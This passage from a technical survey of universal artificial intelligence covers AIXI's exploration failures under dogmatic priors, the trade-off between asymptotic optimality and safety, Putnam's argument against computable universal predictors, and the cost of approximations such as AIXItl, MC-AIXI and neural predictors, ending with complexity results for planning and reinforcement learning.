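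In the two-action example, suppose the agent tries the risky action at step 100 and gets no reward. This rules out every hypothesis on which the action would have started giving rewards by then, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Trying again would mean giving up one safe reward. Even if the action gave the maximum reward at once under every other remaining hypothesis, another try would be worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from playing safe. While the agent plays safe, it learns nothing new about the risky action, so the comparison never changes and it never tries again. By the same calculation, a failure as early as step 9 would be enough to stop it from trying again.

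If the risky action does start yielding reward at step 1,000, the agent will collect 0.5 per step forever when it could have collected 1. The agent has not miscalculated. It assigned this outcome a probability of less than one in a hundred, and an agent that kept checking would usually collect less reward. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether one judges the agent by its average over the prior or by its results in the actual environment.

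Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. Because early rewards count most, the agent has to start exploiting before it knows much, when its decisions still depend heavily on the prior. It then explores too little to correct the prior's biases. They mention an important exception for Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable. There, a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead becomes strongly asymptotically optimal. But that assumption rules out traps, and as the horizon grows, the reward lost by exploring shrinks relative to what the agent might gain.

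### Beliefs that AIXI never tests

With a bad enough prior, AIXI may not explore at all. Leike and Hutter show this with a "dogmatic prior", which they can build for any computable policy π, however poor. They add a hypothesis ν to AIXI's ordinary prior, giving ν a weight of 1/2 and multiplying the ordinary weights by ε/2. This hypothesis makes the same predictions as ordinary AIXI as long as the agent follows π, but predicts a reward of 0 forever after the first departure from π.

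With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99% sure that departing from π leads to ruin. While it follows π, ν and the ordinary hypotheses predict its percepts equally well, so Bayes' rule never changes that probability. The expected value of departing is at most 0.01/1.01, slightly less than 0.01. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as that policy's expected value stays above 0.01, even though a single departure without ruin would refute ν.

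Suppose the task is to predict bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. The rewards reveal what each bit was, so the agent may know the sequence, but it expects that acting on this knowledge would ruin its future rewards.

The dogmatic prior is universal, meaning that it gives every computable environment some weight. On its reference machine, ordinary programs are about 7 bits longer than before, because 2^(−7) is slightly less than 0.01. Those 7 bits allow Solomonoff's predictor about 7 extra mistakes, but they can determine everything AIXI ever does. For prediction, a theorem guarantees that changing the reference machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no equivalent guarantee.

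The usual remedy of choosing a "natural" machine is also harder to apply. If π is a simple policy such as "do nothing", the ordinary machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a short program, and the reverse simulation takes only those 7 bits, so a rule against machines that need long interpreters wouldn't exclude the dogmatic machine. Supplying background knowledge as earlier data doesn't help either if all the data come from following π.

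Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" concerns an agent that cares only about its first *m* steps. They modify the reference machine so that it scrambles the agent's first *m* actions with *m* random bits before any program reads them. Every action then looks equally good, so what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties. This machine does need a long interpreter, since running ordinary programs on it takes *m* extra bits, and that makes the prior much easier to dismiss as unnatural.

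### The Legg-Hutter intelligence score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does across all computable environments:

Υ(π) = the sum over environments ν of (the prior weight of ν) × (the value of policy π in ν).

The score is a sum that gives simpler environments more weight, as AIXI does. AIXI maximises this sum, so it gets the highest possible score by definition. *From AGI to ASI* presents AIXI's optimality as the basis for the score and AIXI as its upper bound.

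Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's top score depends on using the same reference machine for the agent and the score. If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and the score uses ordinary weights, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest that any policy could get. Changing the score's weights instead of AIXI's prior can also give AIXI a low score. If almost all of the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI scores close to 0 and an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. With other weights, an agent that does nothing scores within any chosen margin of the maximum.

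Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This does not set AIXI apart from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal, even the worst. For any policy, and any other that acts differently at some point, some computable environment rewards the first policy's action there forever and punishes the other's. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a "relative theory of intelligence" because its results depend on the choice of universal Turing machine.

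These existence proofs use priors designed to cause problems, so they don't show that a prior chosen for other reasons would make AIXI dogmatic. Someone with grounds for preferring one reference machine can still use the score, but those grounds have to come from outside the theory. Orseau's result is harder to dismiss because it applies to every fixed prior.

### What more exploration costs

Some Bayesian agents do learn to act well with any prior that gives the true environment some weight. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, then picks again. The true environment's probability never shrinks to zero, so the agent keeps returning to the best policy for that environment. It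 also keeps testing any false hypothesis that predicts more reward. An agent that is 99% sure of the dogmatic hypothesis would still pick a different environment about once in every hundred picks.

The expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value provably shrinks to zero in any countable class of environments. If the environment also lets an agent recover from a bad start, its average regret per step shrinks to zero too, given mild conditions on the discounting. Neither guarantee includes a rate of convergence, so they don't bound how long the agent will take to perform well.

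Leike and colleagues also show how much reward an agent can give up through the extra exploration. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of *n* others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With *n* = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first lever and gives up a total reward of about 1 over 1,000 steps. The sampling agent tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, so it gives up about 500. From then on it gets 0.001 more per step than the Bayes-optimal agent, and would need another half a million steps to catch up.

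*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality in finite and compact classes of environments for agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis they have not ruled out. The dogmatic prior would not be a problem for such an agent, because it gives little weight to a prediction of ruin while a more favourable hypothesis remains.

That attitude is dangerous if the prediction is correct. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that such danger is unavoidable for any agent that explores enough to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They assume only that the true environment offers no "heaven", meaning no way to approach the maximum reward at every step for ever. With probability 1, any given event then either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either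 destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

The proof considers an agent that tries a course of action only a finite number of times, say 20. Some computable environment is consistent with everything the agent has seen but would give maximum reward forever after a 21st try. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop at 20, or at any other number. It must try every computable course of action infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If one of them has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of survival drops below 1% by 500 tries and keeps falling.

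Cohen and colleagues call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing many other abilities too. Weakly asymptotically optimal agents fare little better, because either they are destroyed or their opportunities to destroy themselves become rare. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Since he never tested it, he could not rule out that he was missing out on a great deal.

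AIXI avoids this fate because it is not asymptotically optimal. It can decide that a further test isn't worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable, but it has no guarantee of finding the best policy. No agent can have both that guarantee and lasting safety in an unknown, dangerous environment.

One proposed solution is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor choose the action whenever it explores. It asks more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability of asking falls to zero over time. In the limit, it does at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment with a trap and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and earlier asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is modest, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor's choices. But a mentor can give the agent in front of the two doors information about danger without the agent having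 to take the risk itself.

### An agent outside its own hypotheses

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive its actions as input, and none of them describes how AIXI chooses those actions. In this model, nothing in the environment can alter the agent's reasoning, so damage to the machine that runs it could appear only as a change in its percepts.

AIXI can represent something like death because some of the programs it considers stop printing. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a choice between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 2 but ends the interaction half of the time. If each reward counts half as much as the one before, the first action is worth 1 in total and the second is worth 2/3. AIXI's usual rule assigns zero value to everything after the end, so it would choose the first. However, Wyeth and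 Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability AIXI gives to such an ending tends to match a real chance of death.

AIXI may also fail to learn an environment that contains another AIXI. No program computes AIXI's choices, so such an environment is not computable and is not among AIXI's hypotheses. The bound on AIXI's prediction errors therefore doesn't apply. Game theorists say that such an agent lacks a "grain of truth" because it gives the true environment no weight.

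*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* tries to repair this by replacing environments with whole universes that include the agent. The agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so it can treat its actions as evidence about the rest of the universe. Suppose it plays a one-off game against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, but the embedded agent expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates.

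The framework uses a reflective oracle so that the agents' hypotheses can include universes containing agents like themselves. The oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that use the oracle. When a definite answer would lead to a contradiction, it answers at random. With the oracle, the agents' predictions converge to the truth even while the other agents are still learning.

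This guarantee again concerns what actually happens. The agents settle into a "subjective embedded equilibrium," in which each agent's policy is the best according to its own beliefs, but those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Including the agent in its own model fills the gap in its hypotheses, but it doesn't make the agent explore more.

### Sorting the failures by cause

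All of these failures survive the unlimited-computation test, since AIXI already has unlimited computation.

| Failure | Cause | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A long search for a hidden sequence | Missing information: each failed try rules out very little | More tries, or feedback on partial success |
| A fatal door | A trap: the test that would identify the door cannot be undone | Advance information, for example from a mentor |
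| Exploration that stops | Missing information that the agent expects to cost more than it is worth | Extra exploration, with a risk of destruction |
| A dogmatic belief | The prior: the agent's own policy never produces evidence against it | A different prior, or a single departure from the policy |
| An environment that contains another AIXI | The hypotheses leave out the true environment | Hypotheses that include agents of the same kind |

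The last row comes closest to an exception, since AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses only because no program computes it. But a faster computer would not help, because no finite amount of computation is enough to compute AIXI.

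## Why can no computer run these agents, and what do approximations cost?

No program computes Solomonoff's predictions or AIXI's actions. Some programs approach Solomonoff's predictions, but nobody running one can tell how close it has come. Restricting the ideal to short programs with a time limit makes it possible to compute exactly, but doing so usually takes more computing power than anyone has. Faster computers can make this restricted version more practical, but they can't make the full ideal computable. People often call both "uncomputable", which hides this difference.

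### Approaching the ideal without knowing how close

One can approximate Solomonoff's M(x) by running every possible program, a few steps of each at a time, and adding a program's weight to a total when it prints x. The total never falls, and it tends to M(x). But one can't tell how much weight is still to come, because a program that has printed nothing so far may be stuck in a loop or about to print x, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general method can determine which.

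Predictions are worse, because the probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such totals. Suppose the programs found so far have a total weight of 4 units, of which 1 unit continues with a 1. The estimated probability of a 1 is 25%. If a slow but short program with a weight of 16 units then prints x followed by a 1, the estimate jumps to 17/20, or 85%. Another slow program could bring it down again. The programs that must finish before the estimate is final include the six-state machine with a 60-bit description, which runs longer than any physical process could last.

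Leike shows that Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable once they are normalised so that the two probabilities for the next bit add up to one. This means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converges on them. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), limit-computable problems are the hardest that an ordinary computer can approximate. Anything harder needs an imaginary device that can tell whether programs halt.

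### Putnam's argument

No program can match Solomonoff's guarantee, even by computing something other than M itself. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

The construction that defeats M^q also works against any computable predictor p. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which p assigns the lower probability, or a 1 if the probabilities are equal, and p receives that bit before predicting the next. Unlike the sequence that defeats M^q, this one is computable, because p is, and a program that generates it needs only a copy of p and a few extra instructions. Since p never assigns the actual next bit a probability above one half, its log loss is at least one bit at every step.

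Solomonoff's predictor, however, makes only a limited number of mistakes on this sequence. If p is 10,000 bits long, the sequence has a K of little more than 10,000, and the limit is about the same number. It follows that no computable predictor can stay within 0.1 of Solomonoff's probabilities on every history. If p did, Solomonoff's predictor would never give the actual next bit of p's bad sequence a probability above 0.6, because p never gives it more than 0.5. But on a computable sequence, the probability Solomonoff's predictor gives the actual next bit has to approach 1.

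Sterkenburg reads Putnam's argument as a conflict between two reasonable demands on a universal prediction method: that it eventually detects every computable pattern, and that it is itself computable. No method meets both. Solomonoff's theory, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, seeks a way around this by admitting programs that may stop printing. This larger class contains a universal mixture of its own members, M, which one can approximate from below. But M's predictions are ratios, and Sterkenburg uses a variant of Putnam's construction to show that they can't be approximated from below. Admitting all limit-computable predictors doesn't help either, because Putnam's original argument then applies to that class too.

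Sterkenburg argues that being able to approach the ideal is not good enough, because anyone who has to issue a prediction must at some point stop and use the current approximation. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and it fails on some computable sequence. If no computable rule decides, no computer can carry out the method. He also cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth. Defenders say that computable approximations overcome uncomputability, and that the choice of reference machine stops mattering because all Solomonoff predictors converge to the truth. They can't say both, because two computable approximations need not converge to the same predictions.

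How much this matters in practice depends on the environment, because the bad sequence for p is tailored to p. Weather doesn't simulate a forecasting program, but an opponent in a guessing game who has a copy of the program could. The opponent would need little more computing power than the predictor. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a predictor that confidently makes the opposite forecast takes about as long to run as the original. One can add this predictor to the hypotheses, but the enlarged mixture then has its own opposite predictor, and adding many such predictors drastically increases the running time.

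### Powerful predictors have to be complicated

In his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) judged that all attempts to turn these theories into practical methods had produced "a mere shadow" of the original. He asked whether researchers had simply not found the right way to do it or whether something more fundamental prevented it.

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* extends Putnam's argument. A predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, it gets every bit right. Putnam's construction turns any predictor p into a sequence that p never learns and whose complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must itself have complexity of at least about *n*, because otherwise the sequence constructed from it would be one of those it learns. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) emphasise in *On the Limits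 of Learning with Computational Models* that this holds even with unlimited time and data. To learn every sequence that a one-megabyte program can generate, a predictor must itself be about a megabyte long.

Predictors of about that size do exist. Let *h* be the number of programs of up to *n* bits that print forever. Writing *h* down takes about *n* bits. To predict the next bit after a history of *k* bits, a predictor with *h* built in runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side until *h* of them have printed at least *k* + 1 bits. It discards those that contradict the history and predicts the next bit of the first remaining program in some fixed order. Programs that eventually stop printing may cause errors at first, but once *k* is large enough, only programs that print forever reach *k* + 1 bits. The extra *n* bits determine when the predictor can stop waiting, information that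 the simple approximation of M lacks.

Complexity is necessary here but not sufficient, since padding a program with a megabyte of random numbers makes it more complex without improving its predictions. The theorem applies only to predictors that must learn every sequence up to a given complexity, so a simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by zeros.

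Legg and colleagues add that the result survives if the complexity measure also counts running time or memory, because flipping a predictor's output takes almost no extra time or memory. They also prove that for large enough *n*, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program learns every sequence up to complexity *n*. If such a proof existed, a short program could search for it and print the predictor it describes, but a predictor that general has no short description. They estimate that this limit begins at an *n* of around 1,000 bits, the size of a very small program. Designers might still build a working predictor beyond this limit, but they could not prove that it works.

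### AIXI is harder still

AIXI has to compare actions as well as predict, and Leike and Hutter found two further obstacles there.

Ties are one obstacle to computing the best action. If two actions have exactly the same expected value, either would do, but a program that can only approximate the values may switch between them forever as its estimates put first one ahead and then the other. It can't determine that the values are equal. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this by keeping its current choice until another action's estimated value is higher by more than, say, ε/2. Once the approximations are accurate enough, each switch increases the true value by at least some minimum amount, so the switching stops.

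The other obstacle comes from Hutter's original definition of value, which adds up rewards over longer and longer futures and in the limit counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing percepts. Applying it requires knowing which programs keep printing forever, and this is harder than knowing whether a program prints one more percept. Leike and Hutter remove the problem by defining value step by step instead, so that each reward counts when it arrives, whatever happens afterwards. (The decision rule for Q given earlier has this form.)

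| Task | Choosing the exact best action | Coming within ε of the best value |
|---|---|---|
| Acting in a known, computable environment | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, with value defined step by step | Not computable, and at most one level above limit-computable | Limit-computable, but not computable |
| AIXI, with Hutter's original definition and endless discounted rewards | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

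The theorem that AIXI is not limit-computable therefore applies to the original definition. For AIXI with step-by-step values, the paper leaves open whether a program can settle on the exact action. The hardness results also hold only for particular reference machines. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal should at least be limit-computable if it is to guide practical research, and their ε-optimal agent meets that standard. Leike's thesis adds an agent that is also limit-computable and is weakly asymptotically optimal, an exploration guarantee that AIXI lacks.

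### Is this a lack of information or of computation?

The agent's history determines Solomonoff's probability for the next bit without any further observation, so uncomputability is not a limit of information. On Putnam's sequence, p predicts every bit wrongly, but Solomonoff's predictor learns to predict the sequence from the same data.

It is also unlike the ordinary computational limit at Lock B, where one knows in advance how many evaluations will be enough. For Solomonoff's predictor, some finite number of steps always brings the estimate within 0.01 and keeps it there, but no program can calculate a number of steps that is guaranteed to be enough. Even with all the data it needs, the agent can't know how much computation it needs. Every practical approximation therefore imposes its own limit on the running time, the length of the programs, or the kind of pattern it considers.

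### Running every short program

In 1973, Levin described a way to search through all programs for a solution to a problem, provided that solutions can be checked. In round *k*, the search runs every program of length ℓ up to *k* for 2^(*k*−ℓ) steps, so each extra bit of length halves the time a program gets. If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, the search finishes within about 4 × 2^ℓ × *t* steps.

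Theorists call Levin search optimal because the factor 2^ℓ depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* proves more generally that no universal search can be faster than another by more than a constant factor that is the same for every task. The constant can be enormous. Suppose a 500-bit program could unscramble the display of Lock B in a million steps. Levin search would take about 2^500 times as long to reach it. If the lock had 128 switches, the search would open the door sooner by trying every setting, since a very short program can do that. The 500-bit program would open the door first only if the lock had well over 500 switches, and neither method is feasible at that size.

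Experience can reduce the constant. If an agent has solved similar problems and uses a programming language in which the unscrambling program takes only 30 bits, the search needs about 4 × 10^15 steps. A computer that does 10^18 steps a second would finish in about 4 milliseconds. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* connects this to meta-learning, in which a system uses earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

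An agent usually can't check an action in this way before taking it. Hutter's AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, uses a proof instead. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that compute each action in at most *t* steps. Each program must also output an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl admits the program only after proving that it never overestimates. At every step, AIXItl runs all the admitted programs and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. It therefore does at least as well as any admitted program.

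The search for proofs happens once, at the start, and takes time exponential in the length of the proofs. After that, each action takes about *t* × 2^*l* steps. With *l* = 100 bits, enough for about a dozen characters of text, 2^*l* is 1.3 × 10^30. If each program may use a billion steps, one action takes about 1.3 × 10^39 steps. A computer that does 10^18 steps a second would need 40 trillion years for that one action, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. With a computer a million times faster, *l* could be 20 bits longer for the same running time. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computation spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, a rate at which *l* could grow by two bits a year.

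### Cheaper hypotheses

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) reduces the weight of slow programs as well as long ones. In a variant by Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), a program of ℓ bits that takes *t* steps to print the data gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ)/*t*. Taking a billion steps therefore lowers a program's weight about as much as 30 extra bits of length would, and by the same reasoning as for Solomonoff's bound, the limit on mistakes rises from about ℓ to about ℓ + 30. This prior makes the predictions computable and requires little extra data, but Filan and his colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm computes it, and the method they give can take doubly exponential time.

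Monte Carlo AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues published in 2011, gives up far more but runs on an ordinary computer. Its hypotheses are context trees, in which the probability of the next bit depends on at most the last *D* bits of the history. There are 458,330 such trees with a depth of up to 5, and each further level roughly squares the number. Context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian mixture of all of them, and the computation per bit grows only in proportion to *D* because trees that share a branch also share the calculation. To plan, the agent samples some possible futures from its model instead of comparing all of them, and uses most of the samples on the actions that look promising.

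Without being told the rules, the agent learned to play close to optimally in several small games, including tic-tac-toe and a poker game with three cards. In a version of Pac-Man where it could see only part of the maze, it improved but stayed well short of good play.

The restriction to context trees causes errors that more computation won't remove. For example, a very short program can print a sequence with 1s at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else. But once the gaps between the 1s are longer than *D*, a context tree can't predict when the next 1 is due, because the *D* symbols before it are all 0s. Under the unlimited-computation test, which keeps the prior fixed, this error isn't computational, because the agent's hypotheses exclude the true source. Yet the designers excluded it only to save computation. Any approximation that narrows the prior to save computation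 can cause errors of this kind.

### Networks trained on random programs

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict what the mixture would predict. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. A network achieves the lowest log loss on such data by reproducing the Bayesian mixture of the programs, weighted by how often each is generated. With unlimited programs, running time and network capacity, that mixture would be Solomonoff's predictor.

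The experiment's programs, written in a language with seven instructions, ran for at most 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and printed at most 256 symbols. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences in all. If programs were drawn by coin flips, a particular 40-bit program would appear on average once in about 17,000 training runs of that size. A network can therefore give such a program its proper weight only by generalising from others. Choosing a better distribution of programs raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold in this language. The researchers prove that, under mild conditions, such a change keeps the mixture universal.

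Larger networks predicted better, and all of them had a lower loss than an upper limit on the loss of Solomonoff's predictor. Grau-Moya and colleagues computed that limit from shortened versions of the programs that had generated the data. The networks never saw those programs. Because the limit is loose, beating it doesn't show that the networks came close to the ideal. Random context trees allow a better test, because context tree weighting can compute the exact Bayesian answer for them. The largest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, matched that answer.

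The networks did less well outside their training conditions. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length, the transformers failed, and LSTMs, an older type of network, performed best. Training on random programs gave transformers a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have Solomonoff's universality, and by Putnam's argument no network of fixed size can have it.

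Later work has addressed the choice of programs. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, Cowsik and colleagues (2026) evolve the program generator alongside the network, and Shaw and colleagues (2026) train a network to approximate a related principle, which favours the shortest combined description of a hypothesis and the data.

### Are language models approximations of this kind?

Language models also train to minimise log loss on very varied data. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues for the view in its title. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) call such models among the most practical approximations to date. They cite networks that match exact Bayesian predictions on non-trivial sources, text-trained models that compress other kinds of data competitively, and a network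 that evaluates chess positions, where memorising helps little.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that low prediction loss is weak evidence that a model approximates Solomonoff induction, since a predictor can exploit statistical regularities well without giving each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. This narrow point is right, because many different priors would produce a low loss on the same text. The theoretical argument for the Bayesian view also assumes that the network can represent the best possible predictor and that training reaches it. Genewein and colleagues report that Falck and colleagues tested language models on data whose order carries no information and found systematic violations of a condition that any Bayesian predictor must meet. They attribute the violations to the gap between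 real networks and the ideal. Even a perfectly trained model would reproduce only the mixture behind its training data, and human text is not a sample of random programs.

### What a small error can cost

A trained predictor always differs slightly from the ideal mixture, and *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) bounds the error this adds. Let η be the predictor's expected excess log loss over the mixture, in bits, across an entire sequence, averaged over environments drawn from the training prior. The added squared error, averaged the same way, is at most η ln 2. In a single environment with prior weight *w*, however, it can be of order η/*w*.

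Suppose η is only 0.001 bits, and a deterministic environment with a weight of 2^(−30) begins with a stretch of data that almost never occurs in other environments. A predictor could match the ideal everywhere except after that stretch, where it gives even odds for each of the next million bits. These errors are so rare under the training prior that they add only about 0.001 bits to the average loss. In this environment, however, the predictor loses a million bits over that span, whereas the ideal predictor loses about 30 bits in total. For Solomonoff's prior, Li and Teng prove that infinitely many environments allow this kind of failure, with an error that grows exponentially with the environment's complexity.

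The theorem shows that a low average loss doesn't rule out such failures, but it doesn't show that trained networks have them. An approximation can therefore lose the most valuable part of Solomonoff's guarantee, which covers every computable environment separately, while its benchmark scores hardly change. The choice of reference machine also matters more for an approximation than for the ideal predictor. Switching machines adds about *c* bits to the ideal predictor's log loss, but Li and Teng's bound for an approximate predictor contains the term 4^*c* × η, and 4^*c* is about 10^60 when *c* = 100.

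Training more on rare but important tasks reduces the risk. If designers devote a share λ of the training to a family of such tasks, the added error, averaged over that family, is at most of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the tasks were before. With λ = 1% and the same η, the second term is 0.1 instead of a million. But the designers have to know in advance which rare tasks will matter.

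## Which tasks need little data but too much computation?

Solomonoff induction and AIXI need too much computation because they consider every possible program. Much narrower tasks can also need too much, even when the agent knows its environment completely or could learn it from a modest amount of data. An agent with unlimited computation would solve these tasks easily, just as it would open the lock with a scrambled code. But for most of them, nobody has proved that a fast algorithm can't exist. The evidence that they are hard is usually a reduction, a proof that a fast algorithm for the task would also solve some other problem that people have long failed to solve quickly.

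### Planning with nothing left to learn

Planning is easy for an agent that has a complete description of its environment and can see the current state. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, state that it takes about K⁴ steps of calculation when the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most K. With K = 100, that is 100 million steps, which a laptop can do in less than a second.

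When the agent receives only a noisy observation of the state, the task is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The board game Battleship is an example, since each shot reveals only a little about where the opponent's ships are. The agent still knows all the rules, but its best action can depend on everything it has seen so far. With 4 actions and 10 possible observations, there are about 10^32 possible histories after 20 steps.

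Complexity theorists sort such problems into classes. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, but most theorists believe all three classes are different.

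According to *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026), planning over a fixed number of steps is in P if the agent sees the state, NP-complete if it sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs in general. If discounted rewards continue forever, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

Planning without observations is hard because it can require solving 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₅ is true", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. An environment can encode this problem by secretly picking one clause at random. The agent sets the variables one by one, observes nothing, and is penalized if the secret clause turns out false. A plan is certain to avoid the penalty only if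 it satisfies every clause, so finding such a plan means solving the formula. In the PSPACE version, the environment sets some of the variables at random and shows the agent their values, so the agent needs a good response to every possible sequence of those values.

Bovy and colleagues show that exact planning stays PSPACE-hard even if the agent sees the true state half of the time, because there is always some probability that it never does. Over 20 steps this probability is about one in a million, so an agent that accepts a slightly imperfect plan can largely ignore it.

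Dobson and colleagues use this idea to plan approximately. They assume that some decoder can identify the state correctly from the current observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If ρ is 1/2, at least one of the decoder's last 20 outputs is almost certainly correct. Which one is correct remains uncertain, but the planner can keep a probability for each of those 20 steps instead of tracking every possible history. For a fixed ρ, the algorithm comes within any chosen margin of the best value in quasi-polynomial time, where the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. If K is 1,000, for example, the polynomial K⁴ is 10^12, the quasi-polynomial K^(log₂ K) is about 10^30, and the exponential 2^K is about 10^301.

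When planning takes too much computation, learning does too. Someone with a fast learning algorithm could run it in a simulation of the known environment and use the learned policy as the plan. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) proves a version of this for bandits, one-step tasks where the agent picks an action and receives a reward. If planning in such a task is NP-hard, learning to act well in it is also NP-hard.

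### A learning task as hard as 3-SAT

A task has a computational-statistical gap if few samples are enough to solve it but, under some hardness assumption, no fast algorithm can solve it. Kane's 2022 paper presents the first such gap for reinforcement learning with function approximation, in which an agent generalises across states rather than learning about each one separately.

In this task, every state has a known list of *d* numbers, called its features. The highest expected reward obtainable from a state is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every state, and the same holds for the value of each action. The agent has two or three actions with predictable effects on the state, but the rewards are random. It must find a policy whose expected reward is within 1/4 of the best. Earlier work showed that the number of samples needed grows only as a power of *d*,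 regardless of the number of states. In ordinary linear regression, which fits such weights to labelled examples, the computation is also easy.

The proof turns a 3-SAT formula with *v* variables and at most one solution into an environment of this kind:

1. Each state carries an assignment of true and false to the variables. At the start, every variable is false.
2. If the assignment fails, the agent's three actions each flip one variable in the first unsatisfied clause. At least one of those three variables must differ from the solution, so some action always brings the agent one step closer.
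3. The episode ends when the agent reaches the solution or has taken H steps. It then receives a reward of 1 with the probability below, and otherwise 0.

Probability of reward = (1 − (steps taken + variables still wrong) / (H + *v*))^*r*

The designer chooses *r* and sets H to *v*^*r*. A perfect player corrects one variable per step, so the number of steps taken plus the number of variables still wrong stays constant along its path. The formula therefore gives both the best achievable value at every state and the reward at the end.

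This value is linear in a set of features. If true is written as +1 and false as −1, the number of wrong variables is (*v* − the sum of wᵢ × w\*ᵢ)/2, where w is the current assignment and w\* is the solution. Raising an expression of this kind to the power *r* gives a sum of terms, each a coefficient times a product of at most *r* entries of w\*. The products are the unknown weights. The coefficients are the features, and they depend only on the current state. There are at most about 2*v*^*r* features.

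With *v* = 100 and *r* = 8, an agent that goes straight to the solution is almost certain to be rewarded, while an agent still searching when the episode ends has at most about a 10^(−112) chance of reward. Even over 10^32 episodes, it would have no realistic chance of learning anything from a failed search.

Someone with a fast learning algorithm for this task could use it to solve a formula by simulating the environment. They can compute the transitions and features from the formula alone, and need the solution only for the reward after a failed search. They replace that reward with 0, which the algorithm can almost never distinguish from the true reward. The algorithm must still find a good policy, so it must find the solution if there is one. A fast learning algorithm would therefore give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT formulas with at most one solution.

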